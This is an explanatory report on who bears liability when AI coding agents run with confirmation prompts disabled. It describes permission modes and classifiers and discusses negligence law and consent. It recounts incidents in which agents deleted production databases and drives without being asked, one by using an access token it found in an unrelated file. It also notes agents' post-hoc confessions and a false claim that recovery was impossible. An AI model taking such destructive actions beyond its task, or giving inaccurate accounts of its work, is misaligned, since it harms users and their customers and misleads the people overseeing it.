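# Who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm with its confirmation prompts turned off

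## What bypass mode is and who stands behind an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and call online services as well as write text. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and other people use them to operate a computer on their behalf. A wrong command can destroy data or send it to the wrong place, so the makers of these products added permission prompts, where a person approves or refuses an action before the agent takes it. Most products also have a setting that turns these prompts off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, labels the setting `bypassPermissions`. Other makers call it "Full access" or "Run Everything", and programmers tend to call it "yolo mode". In this report, "bypass mode" refers to all of these settings.

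When an agent in bypass mode deletes something important, the person who switched off the prompts should bear all, part or none of the loss, depending on what each party controlled and could have known, and on who was harmed. That person is the easiest to blame, but they did not write the command, train the model that wrote it or run the service that carried it out.

### One command and four parties

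Suppose a small company sells appointment software to medical clinics. One of its developers asks an agent to delete the leftover test databases in the company's account with a cloud host. The developer and the company are the user. Besides the instruction, they supply the computer, the access key to the cloud account, the permission setting and any backups.

The harness, the program that surrounds the model and gives it tools, passes the request to the model. The model lists the databases, mistakes "bookings-2", which holds the clinics' live appointments, for a leftover, and writes a command to delete it. The mistake has done no harm yet, because a model on its own only produces text. The model provider, which trained the model, influenced the guess through that training, but the training happened earlier and the provider knew nothing about this company or its databases.

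The command now goes back to the harness, which checks it against a set of rules and the permission setting, then runs it, blocks it or asks for confirmation. The harness developer wrote those rules, chose the default setting and worded the warnings. For Claude Code, the harness developer and the model provider are the same company. For other agents, they may be separate. Cursor's *Run Modes*, a guide to the permission settings of an AI code editor, describes a review step in which a small Google model judges the riskier commands, with one of Anthropic's models as the fallback. One company's model may therefore approve a command that another company's model wrote.

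If the harness runs the command, the platform, in this case the cloud host, receives an ordinary request with a valid key. Whatever the agent's settings, the platform controls how much that key can do, whether deleting a database takes a second confirmation, and how long a deleted database stays recoverable. Another such control is branch protection, a rule on a shared code repository that can refuse changes to important versions of the code. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that this rule still applies when the agent sends changes to the repository.

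*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain from the standpoint of regulation. It includes the developer who trains the model, the deployer who adapts it to a particular use, the user, and the recipient, who experiences the AI's action without having helped produce it. It omits the platform, which has to be added. The paper argues that knowledge is badly distributed along this chain. The developer knows the model's limitations and recorded failures but not what people will do with it, while the user knows the purpose and the stakes but may never hear of the failures. The deployer, often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, customises the model for the setting where the harm occurs. That last observation does not fit Claude Code, whose maker is both developer and deployer and so has fewer excuses for not knowing.

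Reed and colleagues also distinguish choosing a goal, which stays with the human user, from choosing the means, which passes to the agent. In the example, the developer chose to remove leftovers, but no person chose "bookings-2".

### From a prompt for most actions to almost none

The permission setting determines how much a person is involved in choosing how the agent does a task. Claude Code has six settings, and four of them matter here. In the most cautious, which Anthropic calls Manual mode, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer would see the deletion command, with "bookings-2" in it, and could refuse.

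The next setting, `acceptEdits`, lets the agent create and edit files in the project folder without asking, and perform a few other common operations on them, such as moving, copying and deleting. Anthropic intends it for people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each one. It covers only files in the project folder and any other folders the user has added, so a command to delete a cloud database would still bring up a prompt.

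In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, takes the person's place in reviewing each action that the harness's fixed rules have not already settled. It has a long list of actions to block by default, including releases to live systems, mass deletion on cloud storage, and commands that tear down a whole set of servers. The list also covers deleting a database or similar resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user has not named. The developer asked the agent to delete leftovers and never mentioned "bookings-2", so the classifier should block the command. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. The ordinary prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and its error rates are important to the question of defective design.

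A user can also get the classifier to allow an action it would otherwise block, but only by naming the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) is not enough. The conversation therefore records whether the user authorised the particular destructive act or only the general task, which helps anyone who later has to reconstruct an accident.

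In bypass mode, the deletion runs immediately. Anthropic says the setting "disables permission prompts and safety checks". These include the checks on protected files, such as the agent's own configuration and the scripts a computer runs when a user opens a terminal. Anthropic also says the mode gives no protection against unintended actions or prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of the agent.

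A few things survive:

- Deny rules, which a user or an employer writes in advance to forbid particular commands or tools, still block. Explicit ask rules still produce a prompt.
- Some tools that need a person's answer, or that an organisation has set to require approval, still wait for it.
- An attempt to delete a critical path, such as the whole disk, the user's home folder or the project folder itself, still brings up a prompt. If nobody answers within two minutes, the harness refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts it refuses further ones immediately.

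The protection for critical paths recognises only two deletion commands, `rm` and `rmdir`. Anthropic acknowledges that it can miss some uses of them and that other commands can delete the same folders. It also covers only folders that the computer itself can reach, so an instruction to a cloud host to erase a database never triggers it. Recent versions let the user remove this prompt by setting a variable named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` before starting the program.

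Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in a container or virtual machine "without internet access". These are walled-off systems inside a computer, so a bad command can't damage the rest of the machine. The internet condition matters as much as the isolation, because an agent in a container can still delete "bookings-2" if it has a connection and a working key to the cloud account. A developer who wants an agent to tidy up a cloud account has to give it network access, and so can't use bypass mode for that job while following the advice in full.

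### The same setting in other products

Other makers offer a comparable range under other names.

| Product | A person answers the prompts | A second model reviews | No prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Manual | Auto mode | `bypassPermissions` |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Ask for approval | Auto-review | Full access |
| Cursor | Allowlist, with an empty list | Auto-review | Run Everything |

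The rows do not match exactly. Even under "Ask for approval", Codex edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder without a prompt, and asks only before going outside the folder or using the internet. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that this is because Codex has two separate controls. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits what a command can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A user can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox. The flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, removes both, and OpenAI marks it "not recommended". The Full access label in OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, warns of a significantly higher risk of data loss, leaks and unexpected behaviour.

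Knowing that a user turned off confirmation prompts doesn't tell us much about fault, because the user may have left the sandbox on as a precaution or turned it off too. The distinction is even less clear in Claude Code. It has its own sandbox, but by default the agent can retry a sandboxed command outside it, and in bypass mode the retry runs without a prompt unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

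Cursor recommends Run Everything to users who "accept the risk and want zero prompts". The mode has no sandbox and no classifier, though separate protections against deleting files, or changing files outside the project, can still force a prompt. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has a similar `--yolo` option, and GitHub advises users to consider a sandbox before they use it. The equivalent setting in the code editor VS Code is "Bypass Approvals". Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* tells users that the agent will still stop when it has a question that only they can decide, so that they remain involved in matters of judgement. That is some reassurance, but it depends on the model recognising such a question, and in the example the model did not identify one.

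### Who turns the prompts off

The user is the obvious party to hold responsible. In Claude Code, someone has to enable bypass mode when the session starts, using the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or an equivalent setting, and Claude Code shows a warning dialog the first time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, but it does not report how many of those ran inside a container.

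Users also remove prompts without choosing bypass mode. By June 2026, according to the same article, 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent. These users are still nominally in Manual mode. Plan mode normally stops the agent from editing anything until the user approves a plan. But Anthropic explains that the harness does not enforce this block in a terminal session started with bypass mode available. The model is instructed not to edit, but if it tries to, the edit goes through. Even a person who switched to plan mode to be careful could therefore lose files without a prompt.

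An employer can decide whether its developers may use bypass mode. It can install managed settings on their machines, which Anthropic says outrank almost anything a developer sets. The sample file in Anthropic's guide for administrators turns bypass mode off. Since June 2026, companies have been able to do the same for Copilot CLI and VS Code, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026), and Cursor and OpenAI offer administrators similar controls. An employer can also use managed settings to make bypass mode the starting mode and to record acceptance of the warning in advance, so that the employee never sees it. When a firm says that a junior developer turned off the prompts, then, it is fair to ask what the firm's own settings allowed. Claude Code ignores requests for bypass mode in a downloaded project's own settings files, which closes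 off an easy way for a project's author to turn off the prompts on a stranger's machine.

Companies sometimes run agents from scripts with nobody at the keyboard, overnight or whenever a programmer submits new code. By late November 2026, such runs of Claude Code started in Manual mode, where the harness blocks any action that would need approval unless the script's author has supplied another way to approve it. To let the agent do more, the author can list permitted commands, choose auto mode or pass the bypass flag. With the flag, no warning dialog appears, and the flag stays in effect for as long as the script is in use, possibly long after its author has left the company. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, whoever starts them, because each runs on its own machine.

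The maker of the product can also remove the prompts by changing the default. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed Manual mode as the default for Enterprise customers and for programmers who paid through an API key. By November 24, Anthropic described auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, on every plan and cloud provider. Scripts are an exception, and so are organisations that have applied its configuration for American health-privacy law. People who had already set a different default generally keep it. Cursor made a similar change in May, when it stopped offering new users a mode named "Ask Every Time" and made Auto-review the recommended default.

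Auto mode is different from bypass mode, and none of these products starts in bypass mode on a person's own computer unless someone has set it up that way. Still, a developer who installs Claude Code today and changes nothing will see few routine prompts after only dismissing a notice. The argument that the user chose to work without confirmation is much stronger against someone who typed a flag with "dangerously" in its name than against someone who accepted a default, because the harness developer chose the default.

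### What a court would ask, and for whom

Responsibility here can mean moral responsibility or legal liability. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and several people can deserve it at once, in different degrees. Reed and colleagues find it spread along the whole chain, and conclude that placing every obligation on one party would make that party answer for things outside its knowledge and control. Legal liability is narrower. It is an obligation to pay for a loss, enforceable in court. A party often has one kind of responsibility without the other. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness at work without having done anything wrong itself, while a reckless person who happens to cause no loss deserves blame but owes no compensation.

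In England, the United States and other common-law countries, the usual route to compensation for accidental harm is the law of negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them a *duty* to take reasonable care. Drivers owe this duty to other people on the road, but it is open to argument whether a harness developer owes it to a clinic it has never heard of. The injured person must also show a *breach*, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have in the same position. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the trouble of preventing it, so it is hard to excuse omitting an easy precaution, such as a backup or a key that cannot delete live databases.

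The breach must then be a *factual cause* of the loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened without it. This can be hard to establish, because a developer who had left the prompts on might have approved the deletion without reading the prompt. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. A developer accused of turning the prompts off would cite that figure, but most of those prompts presumably concern harmless commands, so it doesn't show how often people approve dangerous ones. A loss can also have several factual causes. The database would also have survived if the model had not guessed wrong, or if the platform had required more than a single request to delete it.

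*Foreseeability* limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable person could have anticipated. Reed and colleagues stress that people are not absolutely liable for the agents they appoint or the machines they use; their responsibility depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argued in 2020 that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable. This is a serious difficulty when no one can explain a model's misjudgment, but less of one for an agent in bypass mode, because the makers' own warnings describe unwanted deletion. Nobody could have predicted that the model would pick "bookings-2", but the law does not generally require anyone to foresee the exact sequence of events.

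Finally, the harm must be a kind of *damage* the law compensates. Physical injury and property damage readily qualify. Financial loss alone, which lawyers call pure economic loss, often does not, and much of what agents destroy is data whose value is financial.

How these requirements apply depends heavily on who is suing. In the example, the software company is both the user and a victim, because it lost its own database. The company or its employee chose the permission setting and supplied the key, and the company has separate contracts with the harness developer and the cloud host. Its claim will depend largely on those contracts and on its own carelessness.

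The clinics are the user's customers. They saw no prompt or warning and did not agree to any AI company's terms. They do have a contract with the software company, and if that company promised to keep their records safe, they may be able to recover for breach of contract without proving that anyone was careless. They have no such promise from the model provider, the harness developer or the cloud host.

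A patient whose appointment for urgent treatment disappeared along with the database is, like the clinics, a third party, someone who neither used the agent nor agreed to its terms. The patient had no say in what the user accepted on screen and, unlike the clinics, has no contract with the software company. If the delay made the illness worse, the patient has suffered physical harm, which is the kind of damage the law takes most seriously, but this harm is also the furthest removed from the agent's action.

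## Four incidents and how blame was assigned

The clinic example is invented, but something very similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor as the harness and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and the company stored its data with Railway, a cloud host. The user, harness developer, model provider and platform were therefore four separate companies, and the rental businesses were in the same position as the clinics.

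### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was wrong. Crane describes what it did next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the following day. The agent searched for an access token, a string of characters that works as a key to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume held the live database, and according to Crane both the database and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

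Crane had created the token so his team could add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete data, and would never have stored it if he had.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. He wrote that he had contacted lawyers. He blamed Cursor for advertising protections that had failed, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were built into its design. He left the model's responsibility for a later post.

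Railway still had the data. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and restored it within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports Railway's explanation that it keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site and that the deletion had only made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on the website. Railway says PocketOS got everything back. Clauday's unsigned summary, *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, puts the final loss at 46 minutes of data but gives no source.

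According to Abdelwahab, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent instead used the API, the interface for other programs, where deletions took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API requests and to the deletion of backups. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. That account places some of the fault with the customer and some with Railway.

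Priebe (2026) argues in *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* that the change shows where the safeguard should have been. This is a fair criticism, but it would be less useful in a lawsuit, because American federal courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof of negligence. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix things.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every one is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab says users could create narrower tokens, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced the broadest token. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, tried the process and found that a token's reach depends on where in the website the user creates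 it, and that even the narrowest kind can do anything within its environment. Apparently no token could be limited to managing domains in the live environment, which was what PocketOS needed it for. Even a token restricted to that environment could have deleted the live database.

### Whether anyone had turned off the prompts

In his post, Crane gives the model, the command and some of the agent's safety rules, but not the approval setting Cursor was using. The missing confirmation step he complains about was Railway's, so it is unclear whether the agent was running in bypass mode.

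Commentators have given different accounts of how PocketOS had configured Cursor. The Daily WTF says the team turned Cursor's protections off, but offers no evidence. It relies on Cursor's rule that a person must approve each use of another company's connector, a ready-made link between the agent and an outside service, unless the user has put that connector on an allowlist. But the agent sent its request with `curl`, an ordinary terminal command, rather than through a connector, so the relevant setting was the one for terminal commands. Priebe, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, says the configuration did not require manual approval for destructive commands, and suggests over-reliance or hubris as the reason. He appears to infer this from what happened.

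Clauday says nearly the opposite, that Crane used "Plan Mode only" and reviewed every line. If so, the harness failed, because Cursor's Plan Mode, like Claude Code's, is meant to hold back changes. Crane doesn't claim to have been in Plan Mode, but he does say that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode's enforcement, after an agent deleted another user's files.

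The settings that Cursor offered at about that time narrow the possibilities. A thread on the company's forum, *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, lists three:

- **Ask Every Time.** Crane would have had to approve the command. But ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared the session log on screen, says the agent did not ask for permission.
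- **Run in Sandbox**, the recommended setting. Cursor says its sandbox blocks network access by default, so the request should not have reached Railway unless someone had opened the network or allowed the command to run outside the sandbox.
- **Run Everything**, which Cursor did not recommend. The command would have run immediately.

ICAEW, the English accountancy body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing to stop it, which also suggests that no prompt appeared. The most likely explanation is that a setting or an allowlist entry let the command through, but a fault in Cursor would look the same from outside, and Crane has not said publicly which it was. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

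The case against Crane depends heavily on the answer. If he selected Run Everything, he chose to work without confirmation. If someone added `curl` to an allowlist months earlier to avoid a tedious prompt, that was still a choice, but a much less informed one. If Plan Mode was on and failed, he had not given up the protection.

### Who could have prevented the loss

Each of the four companies had at least one way to prevent the deletion or make it harmless.

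| Party | What it could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user) | Keep the token where the agent couldn't read it; keep a recent backup with another provider; require approval for commands | The token was in an unrelated file; the newest backup it could restore itself was three months old; its approval setting is unknown |
| Cursor (harness developer) | Stop the command for approval, or block it from reaching the network | The command ran, apparently without a prompt |
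| Anthropic (model provider) | Train the model to report the login problem and wait | The model found another key and deleted a volume |
| Railway (platform) | Offer tokens limited to one kind of operation; delay deletions; keep backups within the customer's reach | The token covered the whole account; the deletion was immediate; the surviving backups were ones only Railway could restore |

The 48-hour delay is the most dependable of these precautions, because it works whether the cause is a confused model, a careless employee or a thief with a stolen key. Railway already had it on its website, so extending it to the API was probably not a large job. A recent backup with another provider would also have worked whatever the cause, and PocketOS could have arranged one itself.

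It is less certain that a confirmation prompt in Cursor would have helped. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits beginning "3d2c42fb", so a user reading it could have seen that the agent was about to delete a volume, but not that the volume held live data. An attentive user would probably have refused, because deleting a volume during a routine task was alarming enough. A user who approves nearly everything might have assumed, as the agent apparently did, that a command issued during staging work would affect only staging.

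Crane wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as an email or text message to a person. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud hosts treat a valid key as sufficient proof that the customer intended the request, and expect customers to protect their keys. That was reasonable when only people and their scripts held the keys. But Railway was promoting a connector for AI agents the day before the accident, according to Crane, so it knew that some requests came from agents. Whether that knowledge creates a legal duty depends on the law on platforms.

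The safety rules written for the agent were the weakest protection. Crane had put them in the project's configuration, and Cursor adds its own instructions to the model. The model receives both as text and usually follows them, but nothing stops the command if it doesn't. Crane acknowledges that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

Each party mostly assigned blame in line with its own interests. Crane blamed his two suppliers. Cooper named the customer's AI first. ServiceNow blamed the surrounding architecture, not the model, and recommended its own product for controlling agents. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, many people on X thought the user could be just as much to blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes a reply, apparently from Crane, comparing himself to a driver who pays for airbags that turn out not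 to exist. The comparison works if Cursor promised a protection it didn't supply, but not if the protection was there and someone at PocketOS had switched it off.

The accident left PocketOS and its customers with lost business and emergency work. Neither Crane nor Railway mentioned compensation in what they published that week. After the recovery, Crane said he wanted to work with Railway to improve its tools.

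### Three other losses

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online teaching community DataTalks.Club, blamed himself. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code to manage his cloud account through Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases according to a written description. Terraform keeps a file recording what already exists. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so the agent began duplicating what he already had. He stopped it and asked it to remove the duplicates. After he supplied the old file, the agent ran Terraform's `destroy` command on everything the file listed, including the live system. This deleted two and a half years of course records and the automatic backups.

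Amazon, the cloud host, found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev had to upgrade his support plan to get help quickly, and wrote that he now pays Amazon about 10% more. He said he had relied on the agent too much, and that by letting it run Terraform's commands he had removed the last safety check, his own review of what Terraform was about to do. A user can give up that review even with the confirmation prompts on. Afterwards he turned on deletion protection and decided to run destructive commands himself. Amazon had offered that protection before the accident, which makes it harder to criticise than Railway.

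The user was less willing to take all the blame when Google's code editor, Antigravity, erased most of a drive in late 2025. A photographer and designer in Greece was using it to build a program for sorting pictures. He had chosen "Turbo" mode, in which the agent runs terminal commands without asking. The agent tried to clear the project's temporary files, but its command targeted the top level of his D: drive, with an option that turned off Windows' confirmation prompt. The files bypassed the recycle bin. Recovery software restored little, though he had copies of much of the material elsewhere.

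The user accepted some responsibility for using Turbo mode, but argued that Google shared it because the company had built a tool with no protection against an obviously dangerous command. Google said it was aware of the report and investigating, but does not seem to have accepted blame or paid him anything. Google had made both the model and the harness, and the command ran on the user's own computer, so no cloud host had a spare copy. His choice of Turbo mode does not fully answer his complaint, because a user who agrees to skip prompts while an agent clears temporary files can reasonably expect the harness to refuse to wipe a drive. Claude Code now keeps a prompt for some commands of that kind even in bypass mode.

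In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service that supplies a coding agent and hosts what the agent builds. Lemkin had not waived any protections, and he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to touch anything. Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable". Masad promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and talk.

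As that last promise shows, nothing in the harness had enforced Lemkin's freeze. It was only an instruction to the model, much like the rules at PocketOS. Lemkin might have chosen a safer way to work, but he had no setting that would have enforced the freeze. Replit controlled both the harness and the platform, so it had few other companies to blame.

The party that accepted blame in these cases was usually the one that had most clearly given up a safeguard or failed to provide one. Grigorev had stopped reviewing commands, and Replit had not enforced the freeze. Where both sides had contributed, as with Antigravity and PocketOS, they argued over blame. The pattern is reasonable, but four accidents that became famous online are a poor sample, and a chief executive facing an angry customer in public has reasons to apologise that have little to do with legal fault.

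None of the four incidents appears to have led to a lawsuit or a settlement, including the one at PocketOS, where Crane had spoken of lawyers. This is probably largely because Grigorev, Lemkin and Crane got their data back within days, and the designer had copies of much of his. The remaining losses were mostly time and inconvenience, which are expensive to sue over. So no judge has had to decide how much a disabled prompt counts against the user in any of these cases.

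### What an agent's confession is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain what it had done. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had acted without being asked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Most news coverage repeated the agent's explanation, but Futurism warned that Crane's account was not wholly reliable because it leaned heavily on the AI's own diagnosis.

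Much of what happened can be established without the confession. Railway confirms that it received an authenticated request to delete a production volume and carried it out. Priebe calls the command "unauthenticated", which is wrong and obscures the problem, since the key was valid. Crane has the text of the command, and he showed ServiceNow the rules file, the session log and the deletion on Railway's dashboard. These records can also be used to check parts of the confession. The conversation would show whether anyone asked for a deletion, and the log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the deletion.

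The rest is the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, and it matters because a mistaken belief about staging is a different failure from ignoring a known danger. But unless the agent wrote something similar before it sent the command, the only evidence is an explanation it gave after being accused.

In its confession, the agent also overstates the case against itself. The rule it quotes in most detail forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The agent reasoned that deleting a volume was even worse and counted it as a violation. A careful employee would probably read the rule that way too, but a lawyer arguing that the agent broke an explicit instruction would have to rely on something else, such as the general rule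 against guessing.

A language model produces such an explanation as it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation. By then the conversation contained the rules, the command, the disaster and an upset user asking why. An apologetic list of broken rules is a natural continuation whether or not it describes what led to the command. The Daily WTF says that a model will confess to killing President Kennedy if asked the right question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that earlier studies found AI agents telling users what will please them.

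ServiceNow also asked Crane whether he had questioned the agent in the original session or in a new one. In a new session, the model would read a record of the accident much as an outsider would. Even in the original session, it would have no separate record of its motives to look up.

Experiments support the suspicion. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. The models wrote these explanations before answering, so even the reasoning in a session log can leave out what influenced the model. Logged reasoning is still better evidence than a confession, because the user's anger and the known outcome could not have shaped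 it.

The model's apology tells us little about whether Anthropic or Cursor was careless. A human confession is persuasive partly because people rarely make up facts that will lose them money or freedom, and partly because a lawyer can question them. The model loses nothing by apologising and has no authority to admit fault for either company. Agents also apologise readily. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes in September 2026 and then apologised. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that another, which the professor had asked to renumber pages, blamed its "own carelessness" for deleting a year of lecture notes.

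An agent's account can be wrong about facts as well as motives. Vanlightly recalls in *Remediation* that Replit's agent told Lemkin the database was gone forever and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data for good, and Replit could have argued that he failed to take an easy step to limit the damage.

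## The user's consent: warnings, terms of service and accepted risk

A vendor facing a claim over a deleted database would probably begin with the user's consent. For an agent in bypass mode, the argument has four steps:

1. The vendor warned the user that the agent would act without asking.
2. The user understood the danger.
3. The user chose the setting freely.
4. The user therefore accepted the loss and can't pass it on to anyone else.

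It is often roughly right to say that a user who turns off confirmation prompts has accepted the risk. A programmer who types a flag containing the word "dangerously" on a machine that has the credentials for a live system has a weak complaint if the agent damages that system. But the user may never have seen the warning, and the danger they accepted may differ from the one that caused the loss. Even a fully informed user can give up only their own claims, not those of other people the agent harms.

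A vendor may argue that the user accepted the risk, a defence lawyers call assumption of risk. It is *express* when the person agreed beforehand, in words, to bear the risk, as in a waiver signed before a parachute jump. It is *implied* when the person made no such agreement but knew of the danger and went ahead. To show express assumption of risk, the vendor would point to its warning dialog and terms of service. To show implied assumption, it would need evidence of what the user knew and intended.

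### A warning that appears once

The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a dialog in which Anthropic asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The program closes if they decline. If they accept, it saves the answer as `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt` in their settings file, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, and doesn't show the dialog again.

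Some users never see the warning dialog, because their employer accepted it for them in advance or because a script supplied the bypass flag. A developer who runs an overnight script inherited from a colleague, for example, has accepted nothing on screen. To show consent, the vendor would have to rely on the flag's name, the public documentation and the contract. Claude Code is stricter about background sessions, which won't start in bypass mode until the user has accepted the dialog in an ordinary session.

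The wording of a warning can also affect whether the user has accepted the risk. A request to accept responsibility makes clear who will bear the consequences, but gives the user little idea of what they might be. IBM's *Auto-approve*, a guide to its own coding agent, is more specific: it lists data loss and file corruption, and describes command-line access as particularly dangerous. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes a mode called "Bypass (trust all)" and adds "Use with caution". IBM would find it easier to prove in court that a user accepted the risk, because people can accept only dangers they know about. Anthropic's documentation is closer to IBM's than to Salesforce's, and a court might expect a professional programmer to have read it. A poor warning might also make the product defective, but that is a separate question.

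### What the user knew and chose

To prove implied assumption of risk, a defendant usually has to show that the person knew of the particular danger and understood how serious it was, so general unease about AI isn't enough. Most programmers know that an agent may delete the wrong file, but fewer would expect it to search unrelated files for a key and use the key on a cloud account, as Crane's agent did at PocketOS.

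Vendors also know more than their users about how agents fail. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mishaps and has published three examples. Agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. Users who had only clicked through the dialog could call a similar accident a surprise, which they could hardly do if they had read those examples.

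How freely a user chose to turn off the prompts depends on what alternatives were available. Before auto mode, a Claude Code user who was tired of prompts could write rules to allow particular commands, use a sandbox or turn the prompts off. Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a preview for its Team plan, and opened it to all users on July 10. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents it as a safer alternative to the bypass flag for long tasks. Someone who picks bypass mode today passes over an easier and safer option, which makes the choice freer but also harder to defend.

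A user can also end up in bypass mode by accident. In the terminal, Shift+Tab cycles Claude Code through its modes, and if the user has enabled both bypass and auto, bypass comes just before auto. A user who stops one keypress early has no prompts and no classifier, though the status bar shows which mode is active.

Employees may also take risks because of pressure from their employer. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a worker kept drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head, though he knew the danger. A stone fell and injured him, and the House of Lords refused to treat his staying at work as consent. A developer whose manager expects the work by morning is under similar but milder pressure, and knowing that bypass mode is risky doesn't show that they agreed to bear the loss.

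An employee's click also probably can't bind the employer. Under Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for companies that use Cursor, anyone who accepts for a company must have authority to bind it, and a junior developer probably doesn't. But the vendor seldom needs the click, because the company accepted the agreement when it bought the product, and the agreement makes it responsible for how its staff use the service. It also wouldn't be sensible to read the dialog as the employee's personal promise to pay for damage to the employer's database.

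A user's consent can also be out of date. Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes a coding agent in which switching to bypass in one chat affects every project on the same machine until the user reverses it. Someone who turned off the prompts in March to tidy a demonstration project may have forgotten by October, when the agent is working on customer records.

Claude Code had a similar weakness before version 2.1.257, when a project's own settings file could start a session in bypass mode. Someone who had accepted the bypass mode warning for one project could then open another, written by someone else, and get no second warning. It would be hard to say that they had accepted the risks of the second project.

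Claude Code handles one case much better. When a user who started with bypass mode enabled approves a plan, Anthropic offers them an option with "bypass permissions" in capital letters and a warning that no more prompts will follow. The user knows the task when making that choice, and it lasts for one session, so it is much stronger evidence of consent than an entry made in a settings file months earlier.

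Even a well-informed choice doesn't always defeat a claim. English courts also require that the person agreed to give up the right to sue, and they seldom infer this from conduct. Most American states now treat a careless decision to run a known risk mainly as a reason to reduce the damages. The complete defence that remains in those states covers dangers inherent in an activity, such as a fall while skiing, but the California Supreme Court held in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992) that a defendant must not increase those dangers.

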